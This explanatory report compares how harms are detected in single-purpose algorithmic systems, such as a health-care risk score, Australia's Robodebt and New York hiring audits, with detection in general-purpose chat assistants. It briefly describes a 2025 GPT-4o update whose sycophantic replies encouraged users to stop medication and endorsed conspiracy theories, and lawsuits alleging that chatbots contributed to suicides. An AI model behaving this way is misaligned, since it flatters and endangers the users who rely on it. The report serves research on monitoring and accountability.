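# Detecting harm from general-purpose AI models compared with single-purpose systems

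## What does it take to detect a harm, and which kinds of system are compared here?

Detecting harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out, once people are using it, whether something bad has happened to someone, whether the system contributed, and how often this happens. Testers can learn some of this before release, but they work in controlled conditions and cannot try everything that users will. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system and its effects after release. Researchers, regulators and journalists learned much of this work on systems that do one job, such as scoring loan applications. Products like ChatGPT, which people use for almost anything, now do some of the same jobs, and it is not obvious that the old methods still work on them.

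Suppose a firm has 300 applicants for one post. It can buy a screening tool that scores and ranks the applications, so that a recruiter interviews the top 20. Or the hiring manager can paste the CVs into ChatGPT and ask who looks strongest. Both methods may produce much the same shortlist. The screening tool is a single-purpose system, meaning an algorithmic system built and deployed for one kind of decision or task in one sector. ChatGPT is a general assistant, meaning a product that runs on a general-purpose model and that users can use for almost any task, so the same manager may also ask it about a rash or a tax form.

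Both routes involve a provider (the company that develops a model and offers it to others) and a deployer (the organisation that uses a model or system in its own work or product). The deployer here is the employer, which may not know it is one if the manager works from a personal account. The screening tool also has a decision point, an identifiable moment at which a system's output settles or shapes what happens to someone. The tool ranks the applicants, and the recruiter rejects the 280 ranked below number 20. The assistant's route may also have a decision point, but it is a few lines in a chat window, and nothing marks it as a hiring decision.

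The applicants typed nothing into either product, but they are affected parties, meaning people who bear the consequences of an output whether or not they used the system. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a way for the public to report problems with AI systems, and they also include people who didn't use the system. For a loan algorithm, the people who might file a report are the loan applicants. For ChatGPT, they could be its users or the users' loved ones. A bank has a list of its loan applicants, but nobody has a list of ChatGPT users' loved ones.

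### The middle case

Money and attention have moved from single-purpose systems to general-purpose assistants, but the older systems remain in use. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift as a decline of specialised systems and a sharp turn towards general-purpose chatbots. Yet when Dai and colleagues looked up the newest entry in a public database of AI incidents, it concerned police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software.

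Ghosh and colleagues also exclude customer service bots and specialist assistants from their definition of a chatbot. Many new products fall into this excluded group, with a general model placed inside a single-purpose product. An AI medical scribe, for example, listens to a doctor's appointment and drafts the clinical note. The underlying language model can do many other tasks, but the product only writes notes. It still has a decision point, because a clinician checks a particular note about a particular patient. In a scribe project that Dai and colleagues describe, a hospital system collects reports from the staff who use the tool, together with the drafted text and its edit history. Such reports can reveal a specific failing, such as a tendency to make errors when patients must take a medicine on a schedule. The cause is harder to trace than in a purely single-purpose system, because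 the fault may lie in the model, in the product around it, or in how the two fit together.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company's assistants had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. A harm that affects one in 100,000 of those users in a given week would reach 12,000 people. However, the figure counts users rather than tasks, so it doesn't show how many of them were ranking job applicants.

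### Five steps from an event to a remedy

Detecting a harm takes five steps. Someone has to observe the event, recognise it as a harm, attribute it to the system, work out how often it happens relative to how often it could have happened, and report the finding to someone able to act. If any step fails, the harm can continue.

Observation fails when an event leaves no trace or when nobody looks at the trace. A rejected job applicant never sees the ranking or learns that there was one. The employer may not see what happened either. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that staff who have an authorised AI tool may still put some questions to another service through a personal account.

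An event can be visible without anyone being able to say that it did harm. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes detectors that flag risk factors for psychological harm in a model's replies, rather than harm itself. In tests on delusion-related behaviour, flags occurred together within a reply, and continued from one turn to the next, far more often than they would have if each had been independent. That makes it more plausible that a run of flags could reveal how a whole conversation is going. But this finding is about the model's behaviour, so researchers would need a separate study that follows users over time to learn which runs predict a bad outcome for them.

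People often disagree about how far a system is responsible for a harm. Between 2024 and 2026, several news stories reported the suicides of people, many of them teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. Families sued, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and had contributed to mental health problems. How much the chatbot contributed to each death is hard to establish, since each person also had a history and a life outside the conversation. In the hiring example, bias in the manager's shortlist may have come from the model, the wording of the question or the manager.

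Turning a count of harm reports into a rate requires a measure of exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Suppose a provider receives 10 reports of a harm from a million relevant conversations in one year and 20 reports from four million the next. The count has doubled, but the rate has halved from 10 per million to 5. An observer without the conversation totals would see only the doubling. A raw count depends on how readily people report, how widely they use the system and how often it does harm per use. Dividing by exposure corrects only for use, so the rate is still no more reliable than the reports. Employers can count the applications that a screening tool has scored, but Mengesha and colleagues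 note that for most kinds of AI harm, figures on use either do not exist or are not public.

The finding then has to reach someone who can act on it. One participant in the workshops behind the NIST report asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An applicant can complain to the employer, but the employer cannot retrain the model, and the provider, which can, may never hear of the complaint. Dai and colleagues include this step in their definition of a reporting mechanism, which requires whoever runs it to decide in advance which patterns in the reports will lead to which action.

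All five steps rarely go well together, but an episode from April 2025 came fairly close. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, users complained online that the new version was annoying and that some of its replies encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Users had observed the harm and recognised it. Attribution was easy because everyone was using the same product and it had changed for all of them at once, and OpenAI, which noticed the posts, could also reverse the change. Exposure remained unknown, because the posts didn't show what share of conversations had gone wrong. Dai and colleagues caution that luck played a part, since the fault seemed to affect everybody and made for funny or alarming screenshots. A fault that affected only a small group and made for dull screenshots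 could have lasted a good deal longer.

### Three kinds of harm

The difficulty of each step depends on the kind of harm. Acute events, such as a suicide or a wrong dose in a clinical note, are the easiest to observe because they happen to an identifiable person at an identifiable time. News-based databases of AI harm contain many of them. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harms that are chronic, diffuse or systemic.

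Statistical harms are visible only across many cases. Suppose the screening tool rejects 90% of the men who apply and 95% of equally qualified women. Women then get through at half the rate of men, but almost everyone receives the same rejection email, and no single woman can tell from hers that anything is wrong. Individuals bear the harm, but fairness, in the senses that courts recognise, is a property of the aggregate. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) addresses this problem with an algorithm that looks for over-represented groups among individual reports. In tests on real vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the algorithm used comparatively few reports to identify the groups that suffered disproportionate harm. These results are encouraging, but vaccination and mortgage lending are both fields where someone records who received what.

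Slow or diffuse harms may involve no event. Ghosh and colleagues argue that people who lean on chatbots for thinking may gradually lose the skill and the motivation to do it themselves, a loss they call "not abrupt or immediately visible". Because such a decline has no date, a researcher would need to compare heavy users with similar people who had not used the assistants to show it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) includes dependency on AI and the replacement of human company among these harms, and argues that only continuous monitoring can observe them as they build up. It also recommends separate baselines by age group, because longer sessions might mean healthy engagement in adults and an unhealthy attachment in adolescents, and an average over both would hide the difference. A harm can also be diffuse because it spreads so thinly over thousands of people that no individual has anything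 to report.

Any of these may also be an emergent harm, one that nobody had named or tested for when the system was released. A screening tool does only a few things, so its buyer can list most of the ways it might go wrong and check for them. An assistant has too many uses for anyone to complete such a list. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) criticises risk frameworks for imposing categories from the top down, based on controlled studies, and instead builds its categories from social media posts in which people describe their dealings with AI. The line between emergent and known harms is blurry in practice. Researchers had already described sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, before the GPT-4o update made it notorious, but OpenAI failed to foresee how severe the problem would be in that update.

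### What the evidence consists of

Most of the evidence about assistants comes from incident records and usage telemetry. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. Definitions vary, and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts hazards, meaning potential dangers, as well as incidents. Usage telemetry is data about real use that a provider collects and analyses, including conversation content and user feedback.

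*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly separates data on how people integrate and use models and applications from data on impacts and incidents. The difference matters for the five steps. Telemetry includes the many conversations in which nothing went wrong, so it can supply exposure, but it usually ends with the conversation. The log doesn't show what happened to the applicants after the manager closed the chat window. An incident report starts from the consequence, but it exists only if somebody noticed that consequence.

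NIST report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, sorts monitoring into six categories, which Rao and colleagues drew from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, operational monitoring whether the service runs steadily, security monitoring whether it is open to attack and misuse, and compliance monitoring whether it meets laws and standards. Human factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact, and large-scale impacts monitoring measures properties with wide downstream effects, for example on human flourishing.

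Harm to people falls mainly under human factors and large-scale impacts, although a compliance check against discrimination law would also detect some of it. These categories fit only loosely, since NIST's examples of human factors monitoring concern the quality and transparency of outputs rather than whether anyone was hurt. The report also covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and excludes indicators of what is happening in society at large. A study of whether junior lawyers are forgetting how to draft contracts would fall mostly outside its scope.

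## How were harms found in systems built for one decision?

Most well-documented cases of algorithmic harm come from systems with a single job, because such systems tend to leave evidence that can be traced. Ideally, the organisation logs inputs and outputs, knows everyone assessed by the system, and can later measure an outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. The person assessed receives a notice and can appeal, and the sector's regulator can demand the records. Few real systems have met all these conditions. In the first case below, researchers had excellent records about patients who had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong. In the second, hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money and some won appeals, yet the system ran for more than four years.

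### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so algorithms help choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

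At the hospital in the study, every patient in the scheme received a yearly risk score. The system automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme. For patients above the 55th, it prompted their own doctors to consider enrolling them.

The researchers had records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could see the insurance claims the algorithm used, the score it produced, and each patient's outcomes over the following year, including diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. They also knew what the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict, which outsiders rarely learn. The algorithm didn't use race, and the researchers could compare Black and White patients only because the hospital had asked patients to state their race.

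Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, although the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients at a given score also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues then repeated the comparison with costs in place of illness and found almost no gap. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted costs well, and its makers had used cost as an easier-to-measure proxy for need. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. An auditor who had checked the scores only against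 cost, the outcome the manufacturer chose, would have found almost nothing wrong.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of patients the system automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but the simulation used patients' actual health, which would not be available when an algorithm makes its prediction. The difference was smaller between algorithms the researchers trained themselves. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

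Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the target to a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The product had a single faulty target, so the remedy was fairly clear once somebody had found it. When the paper came out, the researchers and the company were working on a version for general use.

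The bias still took a long time to find. The earliest scores in the study date from 2013, six years before publication, and the discovery depended on a hospital willing to share its records. No patient could have detected the bias from a single score. A 2024 US federal civil-rights rule gave health-care providers that take federal money until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The algorithm in the study did not use race, so a hospital that looked only for tools with race as an input would have missed it.

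### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent a demand for money to everyone it accused of having been overpaid, so the harm was visible from the beginning. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, some dating back to 2010. Its main method was income averaging. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income for longer periods. The scheme spread that income evenly across the fortnights and, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt a 'stain on Australia's soul'*, treated the averages as actual earnings.

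Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in a six-month job, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then spent six months on benefits with no other income. Averaging that total over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 on benefits, so the person appears to have concealed A$13,000 of earnings while claiming benefits. The error is systematic and falls on people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits.

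People who disputed their debts could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Shorten says in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the tribunal questioned the legal basis of averaging in a series of rulings from 2016. He was minister for government services when he said this, and a political opponent of the governments that had run the scheme. By the end of 2016, public criticism was heavy. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that the averaging used to raise debts was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department went on raising debts from averaged income alone for another 32 months.

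A successful appeal protected only the person who brought it. The tribunal didn't publish first-instance rulings of this kind, so other people who received letters, and their lawyers, couldn't look them up. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later recommended publishing the significant ones. It also recommended that the welfare agencies bring important rulings to the attention of their senior officials, which suggests that those officials had not always been told about them.

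The inquiry found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also described "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light". Robodebt formally had more oversight than almost any private algorithm. But *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes Holmes's list of the institutions that failed to hinder the scheme, including the Ombudsman, the information commissioner and the tribunal.

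The error figures come mostly from the courts. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against roughly 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*. The alleged debts averaged about A$4,100 per person. The Department of Social Services gives a lower count of 416,000 people. Both counts cover people whose debts had no valid legal basis, and neither shows how many of them the government had in fact overpaid by a smaller amount. Averaging was flawed because it couldn't determine this.

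The consequences have lasted much longer than the scheme. A first class action settled for A$112 million, but the Royal Commission then uncovered evidence the court hadn't seen, and the lawyers reopened the case. In June 2026, long after some of those affected had died by suicide, the Federal Court approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In September the government was preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported.

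### Notices that give a reason

People can challenge a decision more easily when they know the reason for it, and US credit law has for decades given rejected applicants the right to learn that reason. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that turns down a completed application must send an adverse-action notice within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's qualifying score isn't specific enough. If the decision relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons.

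These notices are good at exposing errors in an applicant's data. An applicant who has never missed a payment but reads "delinquent credit obligations" knows that something is wrong. But if a lender's model gives too much weight to a factor that is more common among Black applicants, each of them receives a true and specific reason and can't see the pattern from their own notice.

Finding disparities in lending requires comparing groups, which is difficult outside mortgage lending. Mortgage lenders above a certain size must report their applications and decisions to the government, along with each applicant's race and sex, so researchers can use mortgage data to test methods for finding disparities. For most other consumer loans, the rules against discrimination generally forbid lenders to ask about race. Investigators then have to estimate it, usually from surnames and addresses, and the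 estimates are sometimes wrong.

### The four-fifths test

US regulators have long had a rough test for group differences in hiring. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate, that generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. Dividing the second group's rate by the first's gives 0.67, which is below the threshold. The employer would have had to select 48 people from the second group to reach 0.8.

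A ratio of 0.67 does not prove unlawful discrimination. The employer may be able to show that the requirement behind the gap is necessary for the job, such as a nursing licence for a nurse. The gap could also be due to chance, especially when the groups are small. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance only about five times in a thousand if both groups were equally likely to be selected. With five applicants in each group, selecting three from one and two from the other gives the same ratio, and selecting one more person from the second group would close the gap. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, has itself called the test "merely a rule of thumb".

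Passing the ratio test proves even less. An employer that selects 60% of one group and 51% of another has a ratio of 0.85 and passes. With 10,000 applicants in each group, that is 900 fewer people selected from the second, far too many to be due to chance. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the right people were selected, so a tool that chose at random would usually pass with a large enough pool of applicants.

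In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the law on disparate impact, the legal term for such unintended group differences. That September the EEOC moved to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue employers themselves, but they first need figures on how each group fared, which employers hold.

### New York's attempt to publish the numbers

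New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. The summary must give selection or scoring rates by race and sex, and the ratios between them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

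About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). A missing audit may mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all, and outsiders can't tell which. The paper calls this "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors such as a person's judgement. Two employers can therefore use the same software but weight its score differently, so that only one has to publish an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use is covered.

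Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A published audit with a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

The audits that do exist are hard to rely on. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio fell below 0.8. Sixteen percent of the reports relied on test data. Some of that data had little to do with real applicants, and at least one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Employers may also pool their data with that of other users of the same tool, so an audit on a company's website may include few or none of that company's own applicants.

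The most common defect was missing information. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose the most successful group has a selection rate of 50%, and a tool selects 45 of 100 known applicants from another group. The ratio is 0.45 divided by 0.50, or 0.9, which looks fine. But if another 50 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would drop to 0.6. If the tool had selected them all, the rate would be 95 out of 150, or 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27.

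The researchers applied the pessimistic assumption to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, 28% could still be below 0.8. The published figures are therefore weak evidence that the tools are fair, though they don't show that the tools are biased.

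In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published the latest official audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that enforcement was ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had chosen the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had already published something, so its review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

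Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, and few arrived. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer in question. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of how many people were harmed. Timko and Schmidt both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

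The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints better and check published audits more closely. But it declined to study why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. After two and a half years, the law had produced some useful data about the employers that chose to comply but very little about the rest.

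### Reports to a regulator

In some sectors, companies must report harms even if the injured person hasn't complained. Newer laws on incidents involving AI models have adopted this approach.

Makers of medical devices have had to report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1984. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Patients and doctors may report voluntarily. Reports don't require proof that the device was at fault, which brings in more cases but means that a report alone doesn't establish the cause.

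The FDA's reporting scheme for medical devices works best when something visibly breaks, such as a pump that stops or a wire that snaps. When an image-reading algorithm misses a tumour, the scan looks normal, and the patient may get a diagnosis a year later without anyone going back to check the software. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's reports on AI-based devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the system was insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. The reports were concentrated on a few products, and the reporting categories did not suit typical AI faults, such as a model that gets worse because its patients have changed since it was trained. The reports also don't show how often the devices were used.

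Car crashes are much easier to notice. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles or cars with advanced driver assistance, which a human must still supervise. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot exclude a crash because the software handed control back at the last moment. The rule also covers crashes that the software did nothing to cause, such as when another driver hits a stationary robotaxi.

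NHTSA doesn't collect the distance driven along with the crash reports, so the reports alone can't show which company's cars are safer. Carmakers also differ in how much they can learn about a crash. A car that transmits data automatically will produce reports that a less connected car would not, which may make its maker look worse. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the rules, giving companies five days rather than one to report the most serious crashes and no longer requiring them to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. A drop in reported crashes after that date may therefore reflect the narrower reporting requirement rather than safer driving.

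The scheme also depends on companies reporting honestly and on time. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

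## What is lost when the same work is done through a general assistant?

The employer with 300 applicants can use a dedicated screening tool, or its hiring manager can ask a chat assistant who looks strongest. A third option, between these two, is a screening product whose vendor sends each CV, with fixed instructions, to a general model that another company runs. The three methods may produce equally good or equally biased shortlists, but they leave very different evidence.

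The table compares them for an employer in the European Union (EU), whose AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for this category. They now apply to recruitment from 2 December 2027, and the table shows the position from that date. Until then, the records and notices in the first two columns depend mostly on contracts, data protection law and the employer's own habits.

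| | Dedicated screening tool | Screening product built on a general model | Manager using a chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Records** | The tool logs applications, scores and ranks. The employer must keep the logs it controls. | The vendor's product logs scores and ranks. The model's provider may also hold the text for a time. | The manager's account holds a chat history, which the manager can usually delete. The employer may have no copy. |
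| **Notice** | The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. | The employer must tell applicants, but need not name the model. | The employer must tell applicants if the use counts as high-risk. If it doesn't know about the chat, nobody tells them. |
| **Selection rates** | Available by group, if the employer knows applicants' sex or ethnicity. | Available on the same condition, but a change of model can make periods hard to compare. | Available for the employer's hiring as a whole, if it kept a list of applicants. Rarely available for the assistant's part in it. |
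| **Who could complain** | Applicants, who know about the tool from the notice. | Applicants, who know about the product but perhaps not the model. | Applicants who suspect bias for some other reason, or a colleague who saw the chat. |
| **Authority under the AI Act** | The national market surveillance authority. | The national authority for the vendor and employer, and the EU's AI Office for the model. | The AI Office for the assistant's provider, and the national authority for the employer. |

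In all three cases a rejected applicant can also go to court, to the national equality body or to the data protection authority. These routes existed before the AI Act and don't depend on how the Act classifies the software.

The duties in the first column have gaps too. Employers must keep the logs of a high-risk system for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a guide to that part of the Act. The logs may be gone if an applicant hears of a pattern a year later. The duty also covers only logs under the employer's control, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. When a manager uses a personal account, the employer may not control any of the logs.

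### What goes missing

Whoever installs a dedicated tool sets the point at which it will inform a decision, but a manager chatting with a general assistant can reach that point without planning to. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, treats software that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranks are a main input to the decision. It treats software that only extracts and organises the information in CVs as exempt. A manager can move from the exempt use to the high-risk one in two messages, by asking for a short summary of each CV and then for the five best candidates. Even the summaries may determine whether a candidate is rejected, if the assistant leaves out a qualification and the manager never opens the CV.

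AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, make the decision point even harder to identify. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that officials using older public-sector tools had an identifiable moment of judgement, whereas in agentic systems the judgement is spread across the design, the objectives and continual adjustment. This is an opinion piece and its main example is a hypothetical city, but the same could happen in hiring if an agent searched for candidates, wrote to some of them and booked the interviews.

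Selection rates calculated from the chat may also be misleading, because the chat may not include every applicant. Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply, and the manager pastes in only the 40 CVs that interested him, from 30 men and 10 women. The assistant picks 15 of the men and 5 of the women for interview. Within the chat, the selection rate is 50% for both groups, but across all applicants it is 10% for men and 3.3% for women. The manager created this gap before he opened the chat, but someone with only the employer's list might blame the assistant for it.

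Even a complete record of one vacancy proves little. Suppose a dedicated tool puts 13 men and 7 women on the interview list, out of 150 applicants of each sex. The women's selection rate is 0.54 times the men's, well under the four-fifths threshold, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four if sex made no difference. Over ten such vacancies, the totals would be 130 men and 70 women from 1,500 of each, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. An employer with a dedicated tool can add up its vacancies like this. With chat assistants, the records may be spread across ten managers' accounts, and somebody would have to know they existed before adding them up.

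The comparison also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. A name or photograph on a CV may suggest an applicant's sex or ethnicity, but a chat has no field for recording either. The 2026 amendment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, lets employers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect bias, subject to safeguards, but does not oblige them to look for bias. The permission helps an employer that already suspects a problem, but not one that is unaware of the chats.

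Job applicants get no warning when a manager uses a general assistant to assess them. A rejected US borrower can obtain the lender's reasons, but a rejected applicant receives only an ordinary rejection email. Assistants often display a reminder that they can make mistakes, but the manager sees it rather than the applicant, whose career is at stake.

Changes in models and prompts make the remaining evidence harder to interpret. Suppose a provider updates its model halfway through those ten vacancies. The employer interviews 10 men and 10 women for each of the first five, and 13 men and 7 women for each of the last five. The ratio falls from 1.0 before the update to 0.54 after it, but over the whole year it is 0.74, which looks like a moderate and steady gap. An analyst who knew the date of the update could split the figures and see the change, but a manager is unlikely to have noted which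 model was running.

Dedicated tools change too, but their vendors usually have only a few releases and a list of customers to inform. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, write that the leading general models are revised without a pre-announced schedule and with new limitations that even their owners understand poorly. A vendor that builds on a general model can often keep using a fixed version until the provider withdraws it.

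Prompts vary even more. One manager might ask for the most experienced candidates and another for people who would fit into a young team. The second prompt could disadvantage older applicants whichever model is used. If nobody saved the prompts, an investigator cannot tell how much of the disadvantage came from the manager's prompt and how much from the model. Running the same CVs again may not settle this either, because an assistant can give different answers to the same prompt and the version originally used may no longer be available.

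Finally, it is harder to say what a correct answer would have been, because a question like "Who looks strongest?" has no definite target. The US health-care algorithm's target was cost, which researchers could compare with illness. The loss is only partial, because hiring never had a very good standard. An employer can compare a screening tool's scores with later job performance, but only for the people it hired, and managers disagree about what good performance is. Still, an auditor can test a tool that gives every candidate a score out of 100. It is much harder to test an assistant that describes one candidate as "a compelling communicator" and another as "solid", and a manager's satisfaction with the answer is no evidence that it was fair.

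### Who knows what along the supply chain

Even if the chat survives, other organisations hold the rest of the evidence. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that accountability research had too often assumed a single organisation that builds and runs its own system. Organisations now often use AI as a service. A provider runs the model on its own or rented computers, and its customers send in data and receive results, which they may build into products for their own customers. Each company can see only those it deals with directly and perhaps one step beyond, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon".

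Suppose a general model marks candidates down for career breaks, which women take more often than men. The provider may hold the CVs and the model's replies, but it doesn't know whom the employer interviewed. It may not know whether the vacancy was real, since a student practising for a human resources course could have typed the same thing. The employer knows whom it interviewed and hired, but only for its own few vacancies, and it doesn't know how the provider trained the model. The applicant knows about the career break and the rejection, but has no reason to connect them. To show that women were losing jobs because of the model, somebody would need to combine the CVs and replies with the outcomes from many employers and the sex of the applicants.

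Risk assessments face the same difficulty, because they require knowledge of how a system was made and how people use it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single company will know enough about both, or control enough of both, to assess the risks reliably. They also point out that a company that builds on another company's model inherits its faults, such as bias, and may learn of them only when its own product behaves oddly.

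Their paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. It deals mainly with models that companies build into their own products, as in the table's middle column. With a chat assistant, no vendor stands between the model's provider and the manager. That removes one gap in knowledge, but it also removes the one company whose business was hiring, and which had a commercial reason to test for bias, keep the scores and answer clients' questions about them.

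Providers could learn more about how their models are used by asking business customers who they are and what they plan to do, as banks do, and by monitoring how customers use the service. Cobbe and colleagues suggest both, but warn that monitoring reveals only one or two steps of the chain. A provider that checked its customers' identities would learn that a manager worked for a retailer, but not what happened to the people in the CVs.

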